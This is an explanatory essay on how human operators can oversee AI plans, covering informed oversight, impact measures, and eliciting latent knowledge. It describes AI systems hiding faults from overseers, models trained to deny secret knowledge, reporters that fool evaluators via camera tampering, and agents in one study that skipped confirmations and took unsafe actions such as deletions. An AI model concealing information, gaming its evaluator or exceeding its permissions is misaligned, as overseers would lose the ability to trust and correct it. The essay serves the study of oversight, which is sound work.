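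If somebody claims that no seating plan can work for a wedding, one good seating plan proves them wrong. But if they are right, nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every such guest list. So even if finding a flaw in an AI's plan were like a problem in NP, operators could quickly confirm a particular flaw, but not necessarily that there are none.

This is a serious problem for the argument from recognition, which relies on the operator having to judge only one route. That one route can have any number of consequences. The operator no longer has to think of every way to reach the goal, but somebody still has to think of everything that matters about the way the AI has chosen.

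Leike and Christiano both propose having other AIs look for the problems. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a person reviewing a large body of code that an AI has written. People are bad at finding bugs, but if a second AI points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, the person can confirm the bug quite easily. Christiano likewise argues that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but easy to verify a correct claim that it does. With a critic like this, the operator only has to check the problems it reports.

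The operator then has to decide what it means when the critic finds nothing. As an invented example, suppose that a tenth of plans are bad, and that the critic exposes 80% of the bad ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 plans it exposes 80, leaving 20 bad plans among the 920 it did not challenge, so an unchallenged plan has about a 2% chance of being bad. If the harms are so unusual that the critic exposes only 20% of the bad plans, 80 bad plans remain among 980 unchallenged ones. The chance is then about 8%, barely better than the 10% the operator would face with no critic. The critic's silence is hard to interpret because the operator sees the same thing in both cases, a plan with no objections.

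Operators may also not know how to use the help. Leike told Filan about preliminary experiments in which people who could not code used an AI assistant to look for problems in code, but did not know what questions to ask. This counts against Jiro's suggestion, in reply to Yudkowsky, that a user can question the genie until the answers are satisfactory.

### Judging the planner as well as the plan

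If reading a plan cannot show that it is harmless, an operator can consider how the AI produced it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay on using AI to automate alignment research, separates "output-focused" evaluation, which examines the work itself, from "process-focused" evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a physicist can check the equations in a string theory textbook, while other readers can get some evidence of its accuracy from knowing that several professors with reputations to protect wrote it.

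Most real judgments combine the two. Carlsmith points out that researchers who read a colleague's work often have good reason to think the colleague was trying to do it well, not merely to please them. Such evidence may be harder to get about an AI. People would have to learn how the AI behaves on work they can check, then decide whether it will behave the same way on work they can't.

Evidence about the process that produced a plan can support approving it in a way that reading the plan cannot. If an AI has reported every important side effect in thousands of varied jobs, that is some reason to believe it has done so this time. This evidence is strongest when the new job resembles the old ones, but people probably need the most help with unfamiliar jobs, whose consequences they are least likely to have anticipated. An operator who uses this evidence is also relying partly on the AI's reliability,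 not just on their own judgment of the plan.

How well people can judge the output depends on the subject. Carlsmith thinks evaluation is easiest when a number measures success, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. People also have a fairly strong record in sciences like physics and biology, because experiments and mathematics can correct them. He is much less confident about philosophy, politics and predictions about the far future, where people can do little except think and argue, and still disagree.

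A single plan can raise questions of all these kinds. For the pink cars, a chemist could test whether the paint is poisonous, and an engineer could simulate a day without traffic. Whether people would come to resent living in a city of identical cars is more like a prediction about the far future. Carlsmith's account suggests that operators should be much better at recognising that the paint is poisonous than that people would come to resent the cars, even if the AI describes both outcomes honestly.

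AI systems seem to have a similar weakness. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This gives operators less reason to expect an AI critic to find the subtle social harm in a plan. It is also modest evidence that people can recognise a bad outcome, because the reviewers identified bad research without a formula for good research, though more capable agents may write papers whose faults are harder to see.

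The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because researchers can measure progress most easily on tasks with clear answers. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically, and so can overstate or understate what AI can do in practice. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models from a three-year period tried to reproduce the same piece of research. The later success looked sudden, but a more detailed measure showed steady partial progress. The oldest models produced nothing close enough to a result for anyone to mark, so a person who saw only their work might have concluded that nobody could verify this kind of task. Some tasks that seem uncheckable now may therefore become checkable as AI improves.

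In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike is still optimistic overall but reports little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", even though his team spent much of 2025 looking for ways to use AI to help people supervise them. He also notes that many current safety methods depend on people reading and understanding what models produce, and he expects many of those methods to stop working in the same way once models take actions that people no longer understand. An operator might then still have excellent judgment about outcomes but be unable to use it, because they could not understand the outcome.

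## Whether approval still requires human values inside the machine

Yudkowsky argued that a wish is safe only if the machine granting it shares all the wisher's criteria. An operator who can refuse a plan applies those criteria in person, which seems to free the machine from having them. Whether it really does depends on which part of the process one looks at. Something has to supply a sense of what matters to people at up to three points:

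- in the search, where the AI looks through possible plans and picks one to propose;
- in the report, where the AI decides which of the plan's consequences to mention; and
- in the judgement, where somebody decides whether those consequences are acceptable.

The operator judges whether a plan is acceptable. Approval also makes the search for plans somewhat less critical, because a terrible proposal only wastes time if the operator refuses it. But the machine still has to choose which consequences to report. Painting every car pink would have millions of consequences, and an operator might have time to read about fifty of them.

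### A search that knows nothing about people

In *Tools versus agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) imagines asking a superintelligent planner to prevent human suffering. He thinks its list of plans would look something like killing everybody with plagues, nuclear weapons or tiny robots, followed by a long series of lobotomies. The good plans people might expect to find, such as curing all diseases, might not appear at all. He still thinks the list would be useful, because people could see what the AI had misunderstood and correct it.

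A long run of bad proposals is also dangerous in itself. Suppose that one proposal in a thousand is acceptable, and that the operator approves every acceptable one and 1% of the others. The acceptable share of the approved plans is then

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.091

This operator rejects 99% of bad plans, yet ten out of every eleven plans they approve are bad. If half the proposals were acceptable, 99% of the approved plans would be too. So the search doesn't need a complete account of human values, but it needs enough of one that a fair share of its proposals are acceptable.

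### Deciding what to mention

Karnofsky's planning program ended with an instruction to report the best action. Yudkowsky objected in 2012 that this step only sounds easy in English. A programmer would have to turn "describe the consequences" into a criterion that a machine can compute. Yudkowsky's rough attempt was to increase the match between reality and the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences, which would also require somebody to define "relevant". The machine would then search for explanations that score well on this criterion, just as it searches for plans that score well.

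In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the AI's prediction proves accurate.

Other criteria for scoring the AI's explanations fail in different ways. If the criterion is how good the outcome is, the AI may tell the patient something false that leads to whatever it counts as good. If it is how happy the patient is, the AI has a reason to talk the patient into taking drugs. Armstrong considers scoring a summary by whether people in the future would agree that it was good. The AI could then propose to lobotomise everybody and describe this as curing them, since nobody would be able to disagree afterwards. A definition that ignores human reactions has to state what a good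 summary covers, and the AI may sacrifice anything the definition omits, such as people's autonomy.

Armstrong concludes that the ability to summarise is "nearly the entirety of the problem", because the criteria for a good summary take the place of built-in values. Having operators approve the summaries too doesn't solve this, since they would be comparing descriptions without knowing what was being described. They could train the AI on toy problems and spot-check its summaries. Armstrong thinks this is better than letting the AI act freely, but not much protection when a plan could affect the whole future of the species.

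These arguments mix the problem of manipulation with the problem of omission. In most of the examples, the AI chooses its words for their effect on the reader. Some readers of Armstrong's essay replied that a planning program need not do this, because it could report the highest-scoring plans without any stake in what people do next. That seems right, and such a program would have no reason to drive a patient to despair. But it would still have to leave things out of its report. Armstrong expects an efficient plan to consist of steps like funding a particular laboratory and emailing a particular politician. An honest program with no idea what people care about might quote the email in full without mentioning that it would start a war.

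### Reporting every large effect

Perhaps the AI could report all of a plan's large effects and leave the operator to decide which ones are bad. Arbital's *Low impact* suggests that an AI with a good measure of impact could alert operators to every large effect, sorted by size. Yudkowsky accepted that operators would sometimes waste time checking harmless effects.

Arbital's *Safe impact measure* requires an impact measure to capture every change a person might care about without raising so many false alarms that no plan counts as low-impact. The hope is that everything people care about falls within some simpler category, such as everything worth modelling on a large scale. Aliens with quite different values might arrive at a measure that people would also consider safe, which suggests that the measure need not contain human values.

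If the AI measured a plan's impact by counting the atoms it moved, every plan would seem to have an enormous impact, because every action affects everything. A one-gram object on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Weather magnifies tiny differences, so a sneeze can eventually rearrange much of the atmosphere.

Counting only changes to large objects doesn't help either. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, discuss an AI whose actions leave the Earth slightly off balance, so that after a billion years the planets' orbits have shifted. Killing every human would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass moved. Naiff and Goel conclude that a meaningful measure of impact depends on which changes people care about.

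Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, agree that what people want is "no important impact", but they try to get it without defining "important". Their AI estimates a huge number of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values for all these facts, and X means that somebody turns the AI on, its impact is

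R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given not X)|

The AI then maximises U = u − μR, where u measures success at the task and μ sets the weight of the impact penalty R. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u so that the AI can't make up for a huge impact by doing the task extremely well. They hope that if V contains millions or billions of facts, even a very powerful AI could not do anything drastic without disturbing some of them.

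An AI could sort its report by a simpler version of this comparison, applied to one fact at a time. If ambulances reach 90% of callers within ten minutes on a normal day and would reach 5% on the day the paint dries, the difference of 85 percentage points would put ambulance times near the top of the report. The AI needs no information about whether ambulances matter, but ambulance times must be among the facts it compares. Armstrong and Levinstein's facts don't need precise meanings, because there only have to be enough of them to constrain the AI. Such facts could work well in a penalty but poorly in a report, because an operator who learns that the South Pole will be unusually bright at night knows that something is going on, but not what.

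The method deliberately ignores effects that nobody can foresee. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which happens to swing a very close election. They would count this as low impact. Arbital raises the worry that the method might then let an AI release a poison as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. Whether it would depends on which facts are on the list, since an AI may be able to predict how many people will fall ill without being able to predict which ones.

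Using the measure only to sort a report avoids some of its stranger failures. An AI that loses points for its impact might cure cancer and then kill enough people to keep the death rate steady. An AI that only reports its impact has no reason to do this, unless it also prefers plans with short reports. Both AIs still need a baseline to compare the plan with. Naiff and Goel describe a self-driving car entering a bend, where doing nothing means crashing, so even terrible driving could look like a benefit by comparison.

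Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a measure that uses many different possible goals. An AI would select a broad class of goals that probably includes whatever people actually value, then check that turning the AI on makes little expected difference to any of them. This puts some information about human values into the machine, but much less than building in the values themselves would. The AI has to include ambulances among the things people might care about, but it doesn't need to estimate how much they care or whether a free coat of paint would make up for the delay.

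Whatever measure the AI uses, people can check only a limited number of effects. In the discussion of *Low impact*, Yudkowsky imagines ten checkers who can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, for a daily total of 440. If the AI notices the catastrophic effect but ranks it 1,000th, the checkers never reach it. His critic, apparently Christiano, wanted the AI to learn which changes people would call a problem. He argued that an AI that can learn what a big change is should predict important changes at least as well as if it gave every big change the right chance of being important, say 1%.

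This is a sound argument for a low standard. A plan with 10,000 big changes would have about 100 important ones, and if the AI couldn't narrow down the list any further, a day of checking would cover four or five of the important ones. To do much better, the AI has to tell the important changes from the merely big ones, which requires some knowledge of what people care about.

### Predicting what the operator would say

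Below Arbital's entry on task-limited AI, Christiano and Yudkowsky also debated how much knowledge is necessary. They argued about whether an AI could mostly predict its operator's answers instead of asking for them. Christiano called such an AI a "pseudo-genie".

Christiano argued that the only advantage of asking people every time is that the AI can't mispredict them. He also doubted that an AI could follow instructions safely unless it could already make similar predictions, because he saw little hope of defining harm without referring to what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that an AI might make a burrito cautiously and with few side effects even if it couldn't predict what people would think about how AI burrito-making would affect society in the long term.

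Christiano expected the pseudo-genie to make mistakes, but not ones that "look malignant". He feared a capable machine pursuing alien goals. He thought an AI that misjudged its user's wishes would do something slightly unwanted for a while. In Arbital's entry on act-based agents, he compares the right behaviour to the middle of a huge crater. An AI that lands anywhere inside the crater will do things like ask people what they want, without manipulating them, and so will gradually move towards the middle. Ryan Carey commented that this may hold if the AI's actions resemble the ones people take, but that an AI searching for the highest-scoring action could still find a catastrophic one.

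Yudkowsky's example of an operator approving a fatal plan by mistake raises a similar objection, since more accurate predictions would not prevent that mistake. Christiano maintained his narrower claim that a pseudo-genie is as safe as the fully checked AI as long as its predictions are right. He also made the stronger claim that if the operator behaves sensibly, a prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to be fatal.

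Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the narrower claim, but he asked to whom the error would be obvious. He imagined ten barrels that a person can see into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which contains white balls, and the person is appalled. The prediction is absurd to anyone who can see the balls but quite reasonable given the AI's evidence. An unanticipated consequence is a lot like the tenth barrel, because the operator's earlier answers may never have covered anything similar.

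He also worried about small errors that add up. Suppose that in each round of instructions a person has an independent 1% chance of raising some vital objection. Over 100 rounds they would raise it at least once with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

An AI that always predicts the most likely response would never raise a less likely objection. It could sometimes raise one if it sampled responses in proportion to their probability, but only if it knew about the objection and roughly how likely it was.

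Christiano's narrower claim seems correct with these caveats, but accurately predicting the operator's judgment doesn't help when the report the operator reads is poor. If the report leaves out the ambulances, both the real operator and the predicted one will approve the plan.

### Degrees of "do what I mean"

"Do what I mean" describes an AI that works from what its user wants or believes, and not just from the literal request. Writers on task-limited AI arrange this ability on a scale, by how much the AI has to know about people. Here is how each level might handle a request to cure somebody's cancer:

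| Level | What the AI knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding | Only the task | Proposes removing the cancer in a way that kills the patient, which the operator has to veto |
| "Do what you don't know I dislike" | Which parts of the world people generally care about | Seals the blood vessels it cuts |
| "Do what you know I understood" | What the operator expects to happen | Points out where its own forecast differs |
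| "Do what I know I mean" | What the operator wants, and why | Infers that the operator wants the patient to be healthy |
| "Do what I don't know I mean" | What the operator might want if they knew more | Warns the operator about a fact that could change their mind |
| Extrapolated volition | What people would want if they were far wiser | Acts on that |

The higher levels are more convenient but riskier. An AI with an accurate model of its operator's mind may be able to deceive them more easily, and operators may stop checking an AI that nearly always guesses correctly.

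The AI that knows what its operator expects is especially useful here, because an unanticipated consequence shows up as a difference between its forecast and the operator's. The AI can report that difference without judging whether the consequence is good. If it reported every difference, however, it would report far too much, because the operator has no expectations about where each empty paint tin will end up. An AI that also had a rough idea of what people care about could mention the ambulances and leave out the tins. That rough idea is probably close to the minimum needed for a useful report, and it is much less than built-in values.

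### What language models have changed

When Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued in 2012, no machine had even a rough model of what people care about. Large language models now describe human values quite well, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett accepted that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values. But he argued that they had also expected *value identification* to be difficult. This is the problem of producing a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is. It is a separate problem because an AI that understood people's values might still lie about them or stay silent. Barnett thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones almost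 as reliably as an average person, at least in text. He concluded that value identification was easier than MIRI had suggested, but left open how to make an AI care about the answers.

In his May 2024 note, Yudkowsky objected that people were misusing his essay on wishes as evidence that MIRI had expected AI to have trouble predicting human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump, the device in the essay, isn't even an AI. Barnett replied that he had never accused MIRI of that, and that the essay did present specifying wishes as a hard problem. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can plug a function straight into an AI's goals. The function needs some physical form, such as a person pressing a button, and the AI may discover that it can drug the person or seize the button. Barnett expected people to keep control of that kind of supervision, partly because he thinks evaluating work is easier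 than producing it.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gave Barnett a different answer. He thought the hard part was finding goals that stay good when a superintelligence pursues them as hard as it can. A model may well know whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but matching people at answering ethical questions doesn't solve that problem. Soares didn't think ordinary people could write down such goals directly either.

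Soares's answer is convincing about an AI that acts on its own idea of the good, but less so about approval. To produce a report, someone only has to go through a vast list of predicted effects and pick out the ones an ordinary person would want to know about. A language model can read much faster than ten human checkers. Barnett's claim holds for this purpose, at least for harms that resemble ones people have written about. It is much weaker if the search can find plans whose bad effects the model overlooks.

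In a similar dispute in 2025, JD Pressman argued that the problem of getting an AI to absorb human values and act on them, before it is too powerful to correct, had "basically been solved". A critic pointed to jailbreaks, inputs that make a model drop its usual restraints, as proof that models had not really absorbed the values. Pressman conceded that "solved" was probably an overstatement, but maintained that people now have something that could plausibly serve as a description of human values, where previously they had nothing. Such a description is most of what an AI needs to report to its operators, but it would not be enough for an AI that nobody checks. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present behaviour is fairly weak evidence of what an AI will do once it is smarter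 and has vastly more options.

The AI probably needs a working knowledge of what people care about, and language models show that this is possible. But the AI may not use this knowledge when deciding what to mention. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a model predicts what an action will accomplish, lists ways the prediction could fail, and then tests them. The method separates the last two steps because a model that raises and checks concerns together tends to raise only those it expects to settle easily. Even then, the model looks for effects that conflict with its prediction or with the user's task. Cancelling a stranger's gym booking to get the user into a class might not conflict with either, because the user gets in as planned.

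*The Memory Trap* (2026) gives a more worrying example. Agents did low-stakes coding chores for a user who asked them to stop requesting confirmation, and they saved notes about this. One note by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions, including deletions, and ended "Just proceed." In later scenarios, agents with such notes often did serious harm. Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 81% of coding episodes and 79% of episodes from everyday life, even though the notes came only from coding. For Claude Opus 4.7, the rates were 49% and 58%. The notes also made agents less likely to run optional safety checks. Because the researchers designed the scenarios, these rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. But the agents' behavior resembles the case of Yudkowsky's barrels, because they treated permission to skip questions about small chores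 as permission to skip them when the stakes were high.

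## What an overseer must know: formal models of informed oversight

An AI can know that its plan would delay every ambulance in a city and that people care about ambulances, yet leave the delay out of its report. If people trained it by scoring its work, it may have learned to omit such things. In 2016 Christiano posed the problem of *informed oversight*, which means judging an AI's output with access to everything relevant that the AI used to produce it.

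The model has two agents. A is the AI, and B, the overseer, takes the operator's place.

1. A receives a task and produces an output y, such as an essay, a picture or a plan.
2. B examines y and gives it a score, B(y).
3. Training changes A so that its later outputs earn higher scores.

B wants A to make the best effort it can at U(y), the real value of the output. Scoring achieves this if A cannot predict where B's scores are wrong. In symbols, for every y that A might produce,

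E[U(y), given everything A knows] = B(y)

A then gets the most reward by producing whatever it believes is really best. If A knows of an output that B will overrate, training rewards A for producing it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes this as a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents, which act on predictions of their operator's approval. B can fail to meet the condition even if it is smarter than A, because A may think of things while working on y that B never thinks of.

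Unlike a real operator, B never gets tired or hurries, and it can be far more capable than the system it checks. The model therefore doesn't measure how often real operators approve bad plans, but it shows that excellent judgment is not enough. An overseer with no human weaknesses can still reward bad work if it lacks information that A has.

### Faults that only the author can find

In Christiano's main example, B asks A for an original critical essay and gives it access to a large library. A copies its essay from an obscure book. B could recognise the copying if it compared the two, but it has time to look at only a small part of the library. If there are a million books and B checks 100 at random, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the right one. B may be the better critic and have access to the same books, but only A knows which one to check.

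Arbital adds four smaller puzzles. In two of them, A could easily prove that its work is good:

- **The partial Sudoku.** A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and hands in some of the squares. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of its solutions don't match A's squares, so it can't tell whether they belong to any complete solution. A can settle the matter by showing the rest of the grid.
- **The one-way function.** A one-way function is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 256 bits, is meant to be one. B wants a string that comes from an input beginning with 111. B can't tell by looking, but A can reveal the input and B can run the function on it.

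In the other two, A could prove only that its work is bad:

- **The cat picture.** B wants a picture of a cat with no secret message hidden in it. B can't distinguish clean pictures from the others, so it has to give them all the same score. If there is a message, A can show how to decode it. If there isn't, A has nothing to show.
- **The random string.** B wants a string that does *not* come from any short input beginning with 111. A is supposed to pick one at random. If A cheated, revealing the input would prove it, but an honest A has no input to reveal.

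A comment below the entry draws this distinction and asks how an overseer could elicit the negative arguments. The overseer can easily get proof from A in the Sudoku case because showing the full grid raises A's score, but the only proof A could offer about the cat picture would lower its score.

Unanticipated consequences are mostly like the hidden message, because one sentence about ambulances can reveal a harm but no sentence can show that a plan is free of harm. Some risks do allow a short proof of safety. For example, an AI that plans to delete a database can prove that a backup works by restoring it. But the operator has to ask for this proof, which requires having already anticipated the risk.

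A real piece of work can have both kinds of property. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), a committee of outside physicists, reported that a computer could determine whether the AI's formal proof was valid, but that they had to devise stronger tests to establish that it proved the announced result. The proof passed those tests. They also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier work it relied on, which a proof checker doesn't check.

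If B refused every output it didn't fully understand, it would have to reject every real plan, because all of them have some consequences that B doesn't understand. Looking at A's thought processes as well as its output would expose the copied book, provided that B could make sense of how A thinks. Training models to write out reasoning that people can check is one attempt to make this possible. For the random string, B could make A use a method that is provably random, but Arbital expresses doubt that this would help with very different problems, and an equivalent for plans is hard to think of.

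### Paying the AI to explain itself

Christiano also considered rewarding A for information. A would hand in an explanation with its work, and its reward would be

B's score + w × (how much the explanation tells B)

where w sets how much information is worth. Here is how A might fare on the essay, using invented numbers:

| What A does | Score | Information | Reward if w = 0.1 | Reward if w = 1 |
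|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original essay and explains it | 6 | 1 | 6.1 | 7 |
| Copies one obscure book and says nothing | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Copies from a hundred books and lists every passage | 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 |

If the weight w is small, A gains more from hiding the copying than from admitting it. If w is large, A chooses work that gives it a lot to explain, whether or not the work is good. The original essay beats the silent copy only when w is above 3, and it beats the hundred-book patchwork only when w is below about 0.56, so no weight makes it the best choice. Other numbers could leave a range of weights that works, but B would have trouble finding that range without knowing what A might be hiding. Likewise, if w is large enough, an AI planning to paint cars might choose forty experimental chemicals because they would give it so much to disclose.

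A good explanation can lower the score of the work it explains. *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* (William Saunders, 2017) proposes scoring the work and the explanation separately. B scores the work before reading the new explanation, but uses everything it learned from earlier ones. It then rewards the explanation only if it contains something new. The first time A finds a way to disguise copying, it does best to use the trick and reveal it, because B gives a high reward for both the work and the explanation. The second time, B recognises the trick and rewards neither.

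This resembles the rewards companies pay for reports of security holes. It fits plans quite well, since B can reward a bad plan without carrying it out. But the explanations have to generalise, because learning that one essay came from one book does little to help B spot copying from another. Saunders also points out that A earns a high reward for each type of explanation only once, which makes explaining hard to learn. A may be able to carry out a trick before it can explain it, and until then B has no way to detect the problem.

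### Large penalties for faults that B rarely finds

Another option is to punish concealment so heavily that even a tiny chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that a punishment has to become more severe as it becomes less certain. Saunders applies this to AI in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* by making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection.

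Suppose that a copied essay scores 1 if B doesn't notice, and that B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing. With a penalty of 2 divided by that chance, or 20,000, A can expect

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 20,000 = −1.0001

A would do better to hand in a blank page for a score of 0.

This approach is promising for consequences that nobody has anticipated. B could keep a list of 5,000 things that plans might harm, choose one at random for each plan, and investigate it thoroughly. B wouldn't need any reason to suspect that pink paint would affect ambulances, as long as ambulances were on the list.

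But the proposal makes demanding assumptions. The list must contain at least one item that would reveal the problem, and B must recognise the problem when it looks there. A must know that it is doing something forbidden and understand the penalty. An AI that learned only by trial and error would hand in about 10,000 copied essays, on average, before it was punished for one.

The list's contents are also hard to specify when the forbidden behaviour could be anything. Saunders suggests choosing random places in A's memory for B to inspect, if concealment would leave a trace there. B could instead draw from every possible piece of written advice up to some length. Most of it would be gibberish, but some might persuade B that safe actions were forbidden.

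B usually won't know the chance of detecting a particular fault either. If it sets one penalty high enough for the faults that are hardest to find, A becomes too cautious. A might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because an essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble some existing book by accident. A also has a reason to prefer actions whose faults, if any, would be hardest to detect, which is especially bad for an overseer worried about unanticipated consequences. B could reduce these effects, but not eliminate them, by using a cautious estimate of the chance of detection for each action.

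### The vault and the camera

An overseer who could ask the AI what it knows and rely on the answer would not need bribes or enormous fines. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how to train an AI to answer such questions honestly. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, published their report.

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera would show after each one. People judge the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the AI carries out a sequence whose video looks good. The sequences are often too complicated for a person to follow. This is close to Bostrom's genie with a preview, except that a model usually judges the preview instead of a person.

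Some sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted video still shows a diamond on its pedestal, so a person watching it has no reason to object. More cameras and more attentive people would help, but ARC did not want to depend on always having sensors that the AI could not fool.

The AI seems to have the missing information already, since it probably couldn't predict what a tampered camera would show without representing the tampering internally. So the designers add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the AI's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can see what happened, and hope it will still answer correctly in cases that people can't judge.

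Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* puts what the AI knows into words that people understand. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They answer the question about the diamond as follows:

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in plain view | Yes | Yes |
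| A thief carries it out in front of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a perfect fake image | No | Yes |

Only the last case distinguishes the human simulator from the direct translator, and the designers can't include it in the training data because they wouldn't know the right answer. If people make mistakes in the easy cases, the human simulator does better in training because only it reproduces those mistakes.

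The researchers then looked for a better training method by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it fails. In one round, the builder proposes having a trusted person run the vault, try to fool other people, and then record what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The person running the vault thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. Training now penalises a reporter that copies the observer, because it gives the same wrong answer.

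The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all one hundred. This reporter passes the new test but misses an attack that depends on a property of transistors that no human knows about. The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people more science. The breaker replies that training a network to make good predictions could take much less work than teaching people everything the network has learned. Later rounds consider an AI whose concepts have no human equivalent.

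ARC rejects any method that has a plausible counterexample, because its researchers worried that a method could work on present systems and fail as soon as AI became more capable. This is a sensible way to look for a method that can be trusted with very powerful AI. But a counterexample shows only that a method can fail, and a method that fails in an unlikely case might still help operators a great deal.

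Even with a perfect direct translator, the operator would still need to ask the right questions. People who own a diamond know to ask whether it is still there, but someone planning to paint the cars may never ask about ambulances. The operator could have a language model write thousands of questions about a plan and flag the worrying answers, which would probably catch the problem with the ambulances. This would be less useful against a harm that neither people nor the model would think to ask about.

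The AI must also have predicted the consequence. The breaker wins only if the AI gives a clearly wrong answer despite knowing better, so the research covers only what an AI foresees but fails to report. Wentworth stated this limit in the title of a 2022 post, *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*.

### Research in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving the problem or clearly understand why it was so difficult. By 2026 the clearest progress was in understanding the difficulty.

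The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved towards examining why an AI expects a good result. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returned to the example of the diamond in the vault and tried to separate predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which somebody tampers with the camera. The idea is that a diamond usually appears on camera because it is there, so a prediction that depends on some other cause deserves suspicion. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a tool of this kind as an optional part of a larger programme to describe the algorithms inside a model.

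In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers then tested whether various techniques helped a second model, acting as an auditor, to guess the secret. The most effective techniques involved writing the first few words of the trained model's reply and letting it continue, which often led it to reveal what it would not say when asked directly.

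This is encouraging because a simple trick recovered information the models had learned to deny. But the researchers had planted each secret and could check the auditor's guess, while an operator reading a plan doesn't know whether there is a secret.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally. It calls an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the AI considers most likely. An AI that thinks there is a 70% chance that the sun was shining answers honestly if it says "sunny", even if the day was cloudy. Something is *latent* for a person if they can't observe it directly. Sharing data doesn't remove the difference in knowledge between the AI and the person. A drone might send its operator everything from its camera and laser scanner, but the operator still can't work out an object's shape from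 the raw laser readings as well as the drone can.

They then prove two results about an AI that learns from an evaluator's feedback and always does as well as possible by the standard it has learned:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, the AI will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, the AI may still turn out to be a simulator.

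Suppose an AI is trained on code that an engineer has labelled correct or faulty, and every label is right. The AI could learn to recognise correct code, or it could learn to predict what the engineer will say. Both fit the training data, so the difference would show only when the AI is given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second result is narrower than the paper's title implies. It shows that feedback on behaviour can't *guarantee* honesty if the training method doesn't favour any AI over others that perform equally well. It doesn't establish how likely a dishonest AI is. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, though nobody can be sure that they favour the honest one. The result also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the AI. Friedl and colleagues offer no solution, but they suggest using interpretability, the study of what goes on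 inside a network, to provide part of the feedback.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) tries to influence which solution the AI learns. It trains a model on examples from several levels of oversight, from poor to good, and labels each example with its level. When people use the model, they tell it to answer for an ideal evaluator. The paper cites evidence, including patterns of internal activity that track whether a statement is true, that models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably. The hope is that a model trained on how answers change as oversight improves will continue the trend beyond any evaluator in its training data. It might, but no training example comes from an ideal evaluator, so the model could also learn to treat "ideal" as meaning the best evaluator it has seen. An operator would have trouble telling which it had learned, because the two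 would differ only on harms that even the best evaluator had missed.

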